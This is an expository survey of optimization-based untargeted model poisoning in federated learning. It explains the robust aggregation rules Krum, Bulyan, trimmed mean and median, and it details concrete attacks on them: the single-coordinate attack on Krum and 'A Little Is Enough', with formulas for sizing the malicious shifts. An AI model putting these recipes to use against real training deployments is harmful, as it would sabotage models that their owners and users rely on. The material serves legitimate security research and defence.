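# Optimization-based untargeted model poisoning attacks on robust aggregation in federated learning

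## Federated learning, robust aggregation and the untargeted attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Participants, such as phones or hospitals, train the model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The server never sees the data, so it cannot directly tell whether a change came from honest training. An attacker who controls some of the participants can therefore send changes chosen to damage the shared model. In untargeted model poisoning, the attacker aims to make the model err on inputs in general.

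Since 2017, researchers have proposed robust aggregation rules, which are ways of combining contributions that should work even if a minority of participants lie. From 2018 on, other researchers (and in one case two of the same ones) have attacked these rules by using optimization to find the most harmful contributions that a rule would accept.

### One round, and one liar

Training runs in rounds, which Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, break into three steps:

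1. The server sends the current global model, a list of d numbers called parameters, to the participants, or clients.
2. Each client improves the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (small repeated steps in the direction that lowers the error on a random batch of examples), and returns an update: a gradient, a model difference or the whole retrained model.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n updates g₁, …, gₙ and so obtains the next global model.

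For the main rules of this literature it makes no difference whether clients send models or gradients, as Fang and colleagues note.

Federated learning deployments differ in size and in how data are distributed across clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, distinguish cross-silo learning, where tens or hundreds of clients all take part in every round, from cross-device learning, where the server draws a small sample of clients from a very large population. If 50 clients each receive 1,000 random pictures from a standard image collection, they all hold samples of the same distribution, and the data are iid (independent and identically distributed). If each client holds one person's handwriting, the data are non-iid, and honest updates differ because the clients' data differ.

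The ordinary aggregation rule is the mean, and one liar defeats it. Suppose that five clients report on a single parameter. Four honest ones send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −100. The mean is −19.2, while the median of the same five numbers is 1.0. The liar can also be precise about it. To make the mean come out at a chosen value U, it sends 5U − 4.0, so that −19 yields exactly −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. If the server forms any weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights, client n can send

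gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the result is U. The word "Byzantine" in the title comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine failure is one in which a machine may behave in any way at all, by accident or by design.

Blanchard and colleagues show that an obvious defence, picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, stops one malicious client but not two. When there are two or more, all but one send vectors so large that they pull the average of all n updates far from the honest ones, and the last sends that average. The server picks it because the average minimises the sum of squared distances to the n updates.

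### The rules under attack

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues built against this trick, leaves distant updates out of the scoring. Let m be the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. For each update the server finds the n − m − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − m − 2 nearest gⱼ

The update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate, and the server discards the rest. With the five numbers above and m = 1, each client's score counts two neighbours. The two clients at 1.0 score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the malicious client scores more than 20,000. Krum requires 2m + 2 < n, which allows up to 48 malicious clients in 100. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the work, presented Krum as the first provably resilient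 algorithm for distributed gradient descent.

Keeping one update in a hundred wastes a good deal of honest work, so Multi-Krum averages c low-scoring updates instead:

F(g₁, …, gₙ) = (1/c) Σ gᵢ, summed over the c selected updates

There are two versions of Multi-Krum. In the 2017 preprint, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the pool and repeats until it has selected c updates. This requires n − c > 2m + 2, so a server that selects 50 of 100 updates can tolerate at most 23 malicious clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the other version, which computes the scores once and averages the c updates with the lowest scores, with c as high as n − m and any m below n/2. It cites several papers in whose experiments Multi-Krum outperforms plain Krum in both robustness and training speed.

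Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values of parameter j, drops the β largest and the β smallest, and averages what remains:

F(j) = (1 / (n − 2β)) × the sum of the n − 2β middle values

Here β must be at least m and less than n/2, so the server needs an upper bound on the number of liars. The coordinate-wise median needs none. It takes the middle value of each parameter, or the mean of the two middle values when n is even:

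F(j) = median(g₁(j), …, gₙ(j))

In principle both rules tolerate any minority, 49 clients in 100.

In the five-client example, the trimmed mean with β = 1 drops −100 and 1.1 and returns 0.967. The malicious client would have got the same result by sending 0.8, which hardly stands out from the honest values. Any value below the honest range has the same effect, because the trimmed mean drops it instead of 0.9, and 0.9 then stays in the average and lowers it slightly.

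El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, introduced Bulyan because one corrupted coordinate can slip past a rule that compares whole vectors by distance. Bulyan puts the two approaches in sequence. The server first applies Krum repeatedly to collect θ = n − 2m updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the θ values and averages the θ − 2m values nearest to that median:

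F(j) = (1 / (θ − 2m)) × the sum of the θ − 2m values nearest the median

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4m + 3, so fewer than a quarter of clients can be malicious, or at most 24 in 100. At that limit, the server selects 52 updates and averages only four values for each parameter. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) instead uses n − 2m − 2 updates in the first stage and n − 4m − 2 in the second, so two experiments on "Bulyan" may test slightly different rules.

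Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) proposed adaptive federated averaging (AFA) in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*. The server averages the clients' updates, weighting each by the client's quantity of data and past reliability. It then measures each update's cosine similarity to that average and discards updates whose similarity falls too far to one side of the median. It repeats these steps until it discards no more updates, and eventually blocks clients whose updates it keeps discarding. The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

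Later designs filter updates by spectral analysis, or use momentum and clipping to limit the effect of any one round, but most of the early attacks were shown to work against the rules above.

### What the guarantees cover

Most of these rules come with robustness theorems, but they can still be attacked because the theorems hold only under certain conditions.

Take Krum. Blanchard and colleagues ask that the expected aggregate point roughly the same way as the true gradient g, formally ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0 for some angle α below 90 degrees, and that its statistical moments up to the fourth stay within bounds set by the honest updates. Krum satisfies both demands provided that

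η(n, m) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where η(n, m) = √( 2( n − m + [m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)] / (n − 2m − 2) ) )

The product √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, η is about 19.6, so the true gradient must be about twenty times as long as that distance. Clients can reduce σ by using larger batches, but the gradient also shrinks as training goes on, and once it falls below the threshold, the malicious clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice. The convergence theorem guarantees that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is no larger than η√dσ, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as "almost flat".

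A flat region of the loss surface may contain a saddle point or a bad minimum rather than a good one. As the same paper points out, theory can seldom guarantee more than convergence to such a region for neural networks, even when every participant is honest. Under attack, however, an adversary may have influenced which region the model reaches. The abstract of *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) states the concern as "convergence is not enough".

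Yin and colleagues offer something that looks much stronger, a bound on the final error itself. Let N be the number of training examples per client. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, trimmed mean brings the parameters within a distance of

Õ( m/(n√N) + 1/√(nN) )

of the best ones. The first term is the price of the liars, and the second is ordinary sampling error. The median has a further term of order 1/N. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the two main terms in their dependence on m, n and N, so the rates are "order-optimal".

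An attacker can live with that. The notation Õ ignores constants, and as Fang and colleagues remark, it does not separate 1/√N from 100/√N, although the two mean very different error rates in practice. It also hides the number of parameters. Written out in full, the bound for trimmed mean is proportional to d, and d runs to millions in a modest neural network. The bound for the median multiplies all its terms by the gradient's overall standard deviation, which grows with √d in a linear-regression example that Yin and colleagues work out. The sampling term contains a further √d, so in that example it too grows in proportion to d. The theorem for the median also carries a condition that in the present notation reads

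m/n + √( d · log(…) / (n − m) ) + 0.47·S/√N ≤ 1/2 − ε

with S a measure of how lopsided the gradient's distribution is and ε a small positive margin. The square root alone has to stay below one half, which takes more than four honest clients per parameter even before the logarithm. Yin and colleagues' own experiment with logistic regression on handwritten digits used 40 clients and a model of nearly 8,000 parameters, well outside the theorem. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the median did well in that experiment all the same.)

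The error's dependence on d is not just an artefact of loose proofs. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under the weaker assumption that the gradient's covariance is only bounded, median and trimmed mean must have an error that scales with √(d·m/n), while the best estimators achieve √(m/n). For a million parameters, the gap is a factor of a thousand. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, Yin and colleagues, like Blanchard and colleagues, prove only that the gradient becomes small at some point in training.

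A more recent measure bounds how far an attacker can move the aggregate. Let ḡ be the average of the honest updates and V their mean squared distance from it. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) rates a rule with output F by a number κ such that the squared error ‖F − ḡ‖² never exceeds κV. Bareilles and colleagues define the smallest such κ for each rule and prove that it cannot be below m/(n − 2m) for any rule when m of the n clients are malicious. For 50 clients with 10 malicious, this lower bound is 0.33. In the same setting, they prove that the smallest κ is between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum averaging 40 updates. Both ranges are for a variant that counts one neighbour more than the original. They call this the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is disputable because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had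 already stated a related property for much the same variant.

Taking square roots turns these figures into distances. In the worst case, the attacker in this example can still displace the aggregate by 0.58 times the typical honest spread against the best conceivable rule, and by at least 1.2 times against Krum. No rule can eliminate this displacement, because it comes from the disagreement among honest clients. The spread increases with the number of parameters and the noise of small batches, and increases further when the data are non-iid. The classical theorems exclude non-iid data by assumption, and *A Little Is Enough* (2019) observes that all the defences of its day assumed the workers' parameters were iid. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr run most of their tests on iid data because they regard these as the hardest case for an attacker.

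### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

The untargeted attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy on test inputs in general. Fang and colleagues give the example of a firm that sabotages a competitor's system until the model is useless. Targeted attacks aim to cause errors only on particular inputs. Backdoor attacks are targeted attacks in which the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger planted by the attacker. A backdoor must go unnoticed after training, whereas an untargeted attack only has to get past the aggregation rule during training, and the resulting loss of accuracy is visible.

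The usual measure of an attack's strength is attack impact, which is test accuracy without the attack minus test accuracy under it, in percentage points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best model from the whole training run in both cases. This standard is demanding for the attacker, because ruining the model late in training doesn't count if the server can go back to an earlier copy.

Model poisoning also differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training examples on its clients and then lets them train normally. In the digit experiment by Yin and colleagues, which used data poisoning, two of the 40 clients relabelled every digit y as 9 − y. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, an attack impact of 11.2 points, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with trimmed mean. This is good evidence that the median and trimmed mean withstand this attack,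 but weak evidence that they would withstand a better one, because a model poisoner writes the update directly and can send any vector. Relabelled data yield only the gradients that honest training on bad labels produces.

The attacker controls m clients, either by compromising real ones or by registering fake ones, and m/n stays below one half, since no rule can protect a server whose clients are mostly malicious. These clients can coordinate. Like everyone else, they receive the current global model in every round, and they can compute what they would honestly have sent. Beyond that, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sort attackers by two questions, whether they see the benign clients' updates and whether they know the server's rule:

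| | Knows the rule | Does not know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees the benign clients' updates** | Full knowledge, rule-tailored attack | Full knowledge, rule-agnostic attack |
| **Sees only its own clients' honest updates** | Partial knowledge, rule-tailored attack | Partial knowledge, rule-agnostic attack |

It is fairly realistic to assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, because a provider may publish it to win trust. It is not realistic to assume that the attacker sees every client's update, and papers mostly assume this to find the most damage an attack could do. An attacker with partial knowledge can estimate the average benign update from the honest updates of the clients it controls. This estimate can be quite good if the data is iid and the attacker controls a fifth of the clients.

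Blanchard and colleagues had already allowed their hypothetical adversary to know the rule and every honest update. So the attacks contradict none of the theorems. They work inside the room that the theorems leave open, and they share one form. With u₁, …, uₘ for the malicious updates:

maximise damage( F(u₁, …, uₘ, gₘ₊₁, …, gₙ) )

subject to: the rule accepts u₁, …, uₘ

Damage can be measured as the distance between the aggregate and the benign average, or as how far the model moves against the direction it would have taken without the attack. The condition for acceptance depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, which outputs a single update, the attacker needs that update to be malicious. Against Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AFA, the attacker wants as many malicious updates as possible in the selected set. Trimmed mean and median reject no client outright, so the attacker has no acceptance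 constraint and shifts the output as far as possible. An attacker who does not know the rule needs a substitute constraint, such as keeping the malicious update about as close to the benign updates as they are to each other.

Even so, the problem has as many unknowns as the model has parameters for each malicious client, and robust rules are generally not differentiable, so following a gradient to the worst update is difficult. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cut it down by giving all malicious clients the same update,

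u = ḡ + γp

where ḡ is the benign average or the attacker's estimate of it, p is a fixed perturbation direction, and γ is the scale. What remains is a search for one number, the largest useful departure from honesty that the server will still take in.

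## One corrupted coordinate: the 2018 attack on Krum

Krum ranks updates by their distance from their nearest neighbours. This distance combines the differences in all d parameters into one number, which does not show where the differences lie. An update that differs slightly from its neighbours in every coordinate can be as far from them as one that agrees with them almost everywhere but has a very large error in one coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, the 2018 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault that introduced Bulyan, bases an attack on this.

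### How much room a distance leaves

Suppose that two honest updates differ by about σ in each of their d coordinates. The Euclidean distance between them is

√(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) = σ√d

Suppose an update matches an honest one in every coordinate but the first, where it is off by σ√d. Its distance from the honest update is also σ√d. For a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, √d is 1,000, so an error of 1,000σ in one parameter adds no more distance than ordinary disagreement of σ in all of them. Even in the digit classifier that Yin and colleagues used, which has nearly 8,000 parameters, the error could be about 89σ.

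The attacker does slightly better by starting from the average of the honest updates. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, two independent honest updates have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², the figure Blanchard and colleagues use in their proof for Krum. The average has a squared distance of only about dσ² from each honest update. If the attacker adds an error γ to one coordinate of the average, the result is nearer to the honest updates than they are to each other as long as dσ² + γ² stays below 2dσ², which again allows γ up to σ√d.

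Changing the distance measure does not remove the problem. The p-norm of a vector adds up the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values and takes the p-th root of the sum, with p = 2 giving the Euclidean distance. According to *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, the attacker's leeway grows at least like the p-th root of d, the number of parameters. With a million parameters, that is 1,000,000σ for p = 1 and about 32σ for p = 4. As p grows, the measure approaches the largest single difference, and the leeway in one coordinate shrinks to about σ. But an attacker can then shift every coordinate by σ at once and still be only σ away.

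### Finding the largest error that Krum selects

In the terms of the general attack, the perturbation direction is a single coordinate. All m malicious clients send

u = ḡ + γe

where ḡ is the average honest update and e has a 1 in the chosen coordinate and 0 everywhere else. What remains is to find the largest γ for which Krum still picks u.

An attacker with full knowledge can search for it by running the server's rule at home. It puts m copies of u next to the honest updates, runs Krum and checks whether a copy wins. If so, it raises γ, and if not, it lowers it. Twenty halvings of the interval narrow γ to about a millionth of the starting range. The trials are cheap as well, because γ enters only the distances between u and the honest updates:

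‖u − gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ − gᵢ‖² + 2γ(ḡ − gᵢ)₁ + γ²

The subscript 1 marks the chosen coordinate. The attacker computes the sums over a million parameters once, then works with only a few numbers per client.

We can also estimate where the search will end if we assume that the coordinates of honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ, and that d is large enough for all distances between honest updates to be nearly equal.

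1. Krum scores each update on its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. For a copy of u, m − 1 of these are the other copies, at distance zero. The remaining n − 2m − 1 are honest, each at a squared distance of about dσ² + γ².
2. Once γ exceeds σ√d, an honest update's nearest neighbours are all honest, so its score is about (n − m − 2) · 2dσ².
3. The copies win as long as their score is the lower one, which gives

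γ < σ√d · √( (n − 3) / (n − 2m − 1) )

A single malicious client can shift the coordinate by at most σ√d. Ten malicious clients among 50 can shift it by about 1.27σ√d, or 1,270σ in a model with a million parameters. With 23, the most that Krum permits among 50, the limit for the same model is nearly 4,000σ. The limit rises because the malicious clients send identical updates, which have zero distance from one another and so improve each other's Krum scores. The result for ten clients is consistent with newer theory, since its square is 1.6 times the honest spread, within the range of 1.5 to 7.8 that Bareilles and colleagues prove for Krum's worst case.

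Real gradients do not have equal, independent noise in every coordinate. This probably helps the attacker, because how far a malicious update can deviate and still be selected depends on the total spread of the honest updates, and the attacker can put all of that deviation into a parameter where the honest updates barely differ.

Multi-Krum reduces the damage but does not prevent it. If the server averages 40 updates and all ten copies are among them, the error in the corrupted coordinate falls to a quarter, which is still more than 300σ. Blanchard and colleagues also considered a rule that examines every subset of n − m updates and takes the one with the smallest diameter, but they rejected it because the computation it requires grows exponentially. This rule would not stop the attack either, because a subset containing the malicious copies has a diameter no larger than that of an all-honest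 subset as long as γ stays below about σ√d.

### What one wrong parameter does to training

The attack is compatible with Krum's theorem. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the theorem applies when the true gradient is at least 19.6 times as long as σ√d. At that threshold, an error of 1.27σ√d turns the update by less than four degrees, so the aggregate still points downhill, as the theorem guarantees. But in a model with a million parameters, the corrupted coordinate is off by 1,270σ, about 65 times the size of a typical gradient coordinate, which is about 19.6σ. The server applies this error to the model, and the attacker can repeat it with the same sign in the next round.

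If the loss were bowl-shaped, the honest clients would eventually stop the drift. Their gradients pull the parameter back harder the further it moves from its best value, until they balance the attack at a displacement proportional to γ. This balance is not guaranteed in a neural network. A very large weight can push a unit into a range where its output hardly responds to further changes, so the honest gradients for that weight become tiny. Training may then settle in a flat region with a useless model, an outcome consistent with Krum's theorem. The adversary described in the paper's abstract probably exploits the loss function's non-convexity in this way.

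The attack becomes more dangerous late in training, when the true gradient is small but the noise from small batches still gives the attacker leeway. *Secure-CHG* (2026) restates the distance argument for that stage.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested the attack on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* describes the effect on the existing rules as "strong to utmost". When the server used Bulyan instead, training converged as if the server had received only honest gradients.

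Simpler tests from the same year would not have exposed the weakness. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, six of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. Plain averaging failed, but Krum and the other robust rules ended with similar results, though Krum was among the slowest to converge. Such vectors are far from the honest updates in every direction, a case Krum handles well.

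Non-iid data should give the attacker even more leeway. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks tested on very unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, lower than the coordinate-wise median's accuracy. Those attacks included reversed gradients and relabelled data, so the result is stronger evidence for the general concern about spread than for the effectiveness of this particular attack.

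### Why Bulyan sorts each coordinate

Krum is vulnerable because it compares whole vectors and then copies one whole vector into the model. Xie and colleagues isolated the second problem with a different failure model, in which up to m of the n values in each coordinate may be corrupt, and the affected clients may differ between coordinates. They proved that no rule that outputs one of the received updates is robust to such failures. For example, if there are at least as many parameters as clients, corrupting a different coordinate in each update leaves the server no clean update to choose.

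Bulyan's second stage addresses both parts by averaging the values nearest the median in each coordinate. Most of the updates that the first stage selects are honest, so the median of each coordinate lies within the range of honest values. A malicious value can enter the average only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value that the server leaves out.

If all ten copies of u survive the first stage in the earlier case of 50 clients with ten malicious, the server has 30 values for the corrupted parameter, of which 20 are honest and ten are off by 1,270σ. If the honest values are normally distributed, the ten bad values pull the median up to about 0.7σ above the honest mean. The ten values nearest to that median are all honest, and their average is about 0.6σ too high, compared with 1,270σ for u.

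According to the paper's abstract, the improvement reduces the leeway to O(1/√d). In the underlying proposition, this factor multiplies σ, the spread of the whole vector, which is √d times the spread of one coordinate in the notation used here. The remaining error is therefore on the order of one coordinate's ordinary noise, as in the example, and does not vanish in large models.

A plain coordinate-wise median would also have stopped this attack. In the same example it would be off by only about 0.3σ, and it tolerates 24 malicious clients among 50, compared with 11 for Bulyan. Xie and colleagues also proved that it converges under a condition like Krum's, but with a factor of √(n − m), about 6.3 here, in place of 19.6. *A Little Is Enough* explains that Bulyan was designed to combine the convergence proofs of distance-based rules with the protection of a coordinate-wise rule. That is a sensible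 reason to keep Bulyan's first stage, but the one-coordinate attack alone does not show that the server needs it.

### What the second stage costs

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4m + 3 clients, so it needs 43 clients to tolerate ten malicious ones, while Krum needs 23. The requirement is easiest to derive for the version that selects n − 2m − 2 updates. The last Krum run then has 2m + 3 updates left, the minimum for Krum. If all m malicious updates are selected, honest updates are still the majority only if n − 3m − 2 > m, which means n ≥ 4m + 3.

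In cross-device learning, n has to be the number of clients that report in a given round, which may be small. In *SWB-DM* (2026), a study of robust aggregation when only some clients take part, Bulyan's accuracy fell to 10.00% under both attacks tested as soon as the condition failed. With two reporting clients, no value of m satisfies Krum's requirement either.

With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, the original version runs Krum 30 times, but this takes less computation than the repetition suggests. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that one run takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations. Most of these go into computing the distances between pairs of updates, of which there are 1,225 here. The server can compute the distances once and reuse them as it removes updates from the pool. It must still find a median for each of the d parameters afterward.

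Bulyan also discards values from honest clients. In the example, it averages ten of the 50 values for each parameter, which makes the aggregate noisier than an average of all the honest updates. Clients can compensate with larger batches, a tradeoff that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault consider reasonable.

Sorting each coordinate protects the model if a harmful update must be far from the others in at least one coordinate. Bulyan limits the error in any one parameter to roughly the noise among honest updates, but it does not limit how many parameters an attacker can shift at once. A shift of 0.6σ in each of a million coordinates adds up to a distance of 600σ. *A Little Is Enough* rejected the same assumption, that real damage requires a large change to at least one parameter, which it found behind all the attacks and defences it reviewed.

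## A Little Is Enough: small shifts in every coordinate

The 2018 attack on Krum puts an error of about σ√d into a single parameter. An attacker can move the update the same distance by shifting each of the d parameters by σ, so that no single coordinate looks unusual. *A Little Is Enough* (Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, 2019) uses this idea in an attack that later work calls LIE or ALIE. All the malicious clients send the same update, which differs from the honest average by a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate. *Cronus* (2019) attributes the attack's success to the high dimension of the updates, since small changes to many coordinates can stop a model from converging.

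The attacker needs only partial knowledge, and it sends the same thing whichever rule the server uses.

### Choosing the size of the shift

In each round the attacker does the following:

1. It trains honestly on each malicious client's data and collects the m results.
2. For each parameter j, it computes the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of those m values.
3. It computes s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m, the number of honest clients it still needs for a majority.
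4. It finds the largest z for which φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.
5. Every malicious client sends μⱼ + zσⱼ for each parameter j.

In the general form u = ḡ + γp, the direction p is the vector of standard deviations and the scale γ is z, which the attacker looks up in a table instead of searching for it. Many later papers, including *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), subtract zσⱼ instead of adding it. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both versions lie equally far from the mean.

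The paper's example has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs s = 26 − 24 = 2 honest clients to report values higher than its own. The fraction (50 − 2)/50 is 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This formula comes from the preprint of February 2019, and it contains a slip. The 24 malicious values are not random draws, so only the 26 honest clients can produce a value above the attacker's. At z = 1.75 an honest value has a 4% chance of doing so, and the expected number is 26 × 0.04, or about one, when the attacker wanted two. To expect s honest values above its own, the attacker should use

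φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m)

which is 24/26 in the example and gives z = 1.43. The paper seems to have adopted this version by the time it went to the NeurIPS conference, because one of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019) writes the constraint with exactly this fraction. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) also attributes it to Baruch and colleagues, and computes z ≈ 1.06 for 25 clients of whom 11 are malicious. The preprint's formula would give 1.41 there. Both versions remain in use: *FedGEMS* (2021) has the old fraction, and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) has the new one. Two experiments on "LIE" may therefore use rather different shifts.

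The preprint claims that enough honest values will lie above the attacker's "with high probability". For normally distributed values in the 50-client example, the chance that at least two do is 28% at z = 1.75 and 60% at z = 1.43. Having fewer than two weakens the attack only slightly when the server takes the median. Even if no honest value lies above the malicious ones, the two middle values are the two largest honest ones, which are far from the mean.

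Estimating μ and σ from a few clients adds some error. With 12 malicious clients, the estimated mean is typically off by σ/√12, or 0.29σ. This error changes sign at random from round to round, while the shift does not, so it does little to protect the server when the data are iid. It is a bigger problem for the attacker if the malicious clients hold unusual data. *A Little Is Enough* states that the attacker must control a "representative portion" of the clients. One NeurIPS reviewer asked what portion that was, and whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments had seen the others' updates, because if they had, nothing would support the claim that the attack works with partial knowledge. The algorithm as printed takes only the malicious clients' updates as input. Later accounts differ on what the attacker sees. *XFED* (2026) describes LIE as assuming access to all benign updates, whereas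 *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) computes μ and σ from the malicious clients alone.

### Getting past trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan

The paper derives z from the variant of trimmed mean in Bulyan's second stage, which here averages the n − 2m values nearest the median. If s honest values lie above the attacker's, the malicious value is the median. With 24 malicious clients among 50, the server averages only the two values nearest the median. Both are malicious, so the rule's output is off by the full zσ.

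With fewer malicious clients, the rule averages more values, and the attacker can't expect to supply all of them, but it can still pull the median towards its own value. The server then drops the values farthest from this shifted median, which removes more honest values on the side away from the attacker's value than on the side near it. As a result, the average of the remaining honest values also shifts towards the attacker's value.

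Krum accepts the malicious update for a different reason. An honest update lies about σ√d from the average, while the malicious update has no noise, only the shift, and lies zσ√d away. When z is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the average than a typical honest one. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this. For small enough z, some honest update is farther from the true average than the malicious one in expected squared distance, and some honest update points in a direction less similar to that of the true average.

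In fact z can be somewhat larger than 1. The expected squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one is (1 + z²)dσ², and the same calculation as for the one-coordinate attack gives the limit:

z < √( (n − 3) / (n − 2m − 1) )

With ten malicious clients among 51, this is about 1.26. A single malicious client is limited to z = 1, but it needs no majority against Krum.

If Bulyan's Krum stage accepts all the malicious copies, it increases their share of the updates. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, this stage selects 27 updates, so the malicious share rises from 24% to 44%. The attacker then needs only two honest values farther from the mean than its own, in the same direction, to control the median. The second stage still limits the error in each coordinate to roughly the honest noise, but LIE's shifts are no larger than that.

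### Why small shifts add up

An honest client's noise changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels, while the malicious shift always has the same sign. If the attack shifted one parameter of the aggregate by 0.5σ in each of 100 rounds and nothing opposed it, the shifts would add up to 50σ. Independent random errors of size σ would typically add up to only 10σ over the same period.

The honest clients do oppose the drift. They start each round from the shifted model, and their gradients pull the parameter back towards a lower error. Whether they succeed depends on how large their average step is compared with their disagreement. Xu and colleagues work this out for the version that subtracts zσ. If the server's output equals the malicious update, a parameter with a positive average gradient moves the wrong way whenever

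z > μⱼ/σⱼ

Under plain averaging the malicious share dilutes the shift, and the condition becomes

z > (n/m) · μⱼ/σⱼ

With 12 malicious clients among 51, z must be 4.25 times as large to reverse the same parameter. In practice, μⱼ is often smaller than σⱼ, so a z of about 1 can reverse many parameters at once, and more as the gradient shrinks late in training.

The direction of the shift does not depend on the direction of honest training. If a parameter's average step already has the same sign as the shift, the attack only makes that step longer. LIE therefore does damage by steadily displacing the parameters, and it reverses progress in only some of them.

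### The experiments

*A Little Is Enough* used 51 clients with iid data and small models. The MNIST model had one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters, and it reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model was a convolutional network with about a million parameters, and it reached only 59.6% without an attack. The paper reports the best accuracy from the whole training run.

They began by measuring how much of a shift a model can bear, with no robust rule in place and every client shifted by the same z:

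| Shift | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Shifting each coordinate by half a standard deviation was enough to halve accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the difference between the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results to the difficulty of the tasks. On MNIST, the clients' updates soon align in the right direction, which leaves little variation to exploit, while on CIFAR-10 they continue to differ.

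*A Little Is Enough* then tested the attack on the MNIST model with 12 of the 51 clients malicious and z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and trimmed mean, and plain averaging did best. The CIFAR-10 test used fewer malicious clients, about 20%, and a smaller shift, z = 1. The order was the same, and accuracy reportedly fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under averaging.

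These falls must be relative, because accuracy started at 59.6% and could not have dropped by 66 points. Treating them as fractions of 59.6% gives the accuracies and attack impacts below. The last column is an estimate of how far the attack moves the aggregate, assuming that honest values are normally distributed, ten clients are malicious and Krum always accepts their updates.

| Rule | Reported fall | Accuracy under attack | Attack impact | Estimated shift of the aggregate |
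|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 20.3% | 39.3 points | 1σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 28.6% | 31.0 points | 0.7σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 32.8% | 26.8 points | 0.45σ |
| Averaging | 28% | 42.9% | 16.7 points | 0.2σ |

When all clients shifted their updates by 1σ, the CIFAR-10 model reached 20.9% accuracy, almost the same as under Krum during the attack. Krum therefore seems to have selected the malicious update in nearly every round and discarded the updates from the 41 honest clients.

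The estimated shifts also show why averaging outperformed the robust rules. Averaging gives ten malicious clients only 20% of the weight, which dilutes their shift to 0.2σ. Each robust rule discards some honest updates, which raises the malicious share of the rest. Trimmed mean averages 31 of the 51 values, typically including most of the malicious ones. Bulyan averages 11, more than half of which may be malicious, and Krum keeps a single update.

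A server can't solve the problem by going back to plain averaging, because a single malicious client can defeat it. "A Little Is Enough" suggests assigning one malicious client to defeat averaging while the others run LIE, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the server has switched back. Xu and colleagues extend this to an attack called ByzMean, in which one group of malicious clients sends any vector it likes, such as the LIE update, and a second group sends whatever makes the average of all updates equal to that vector.

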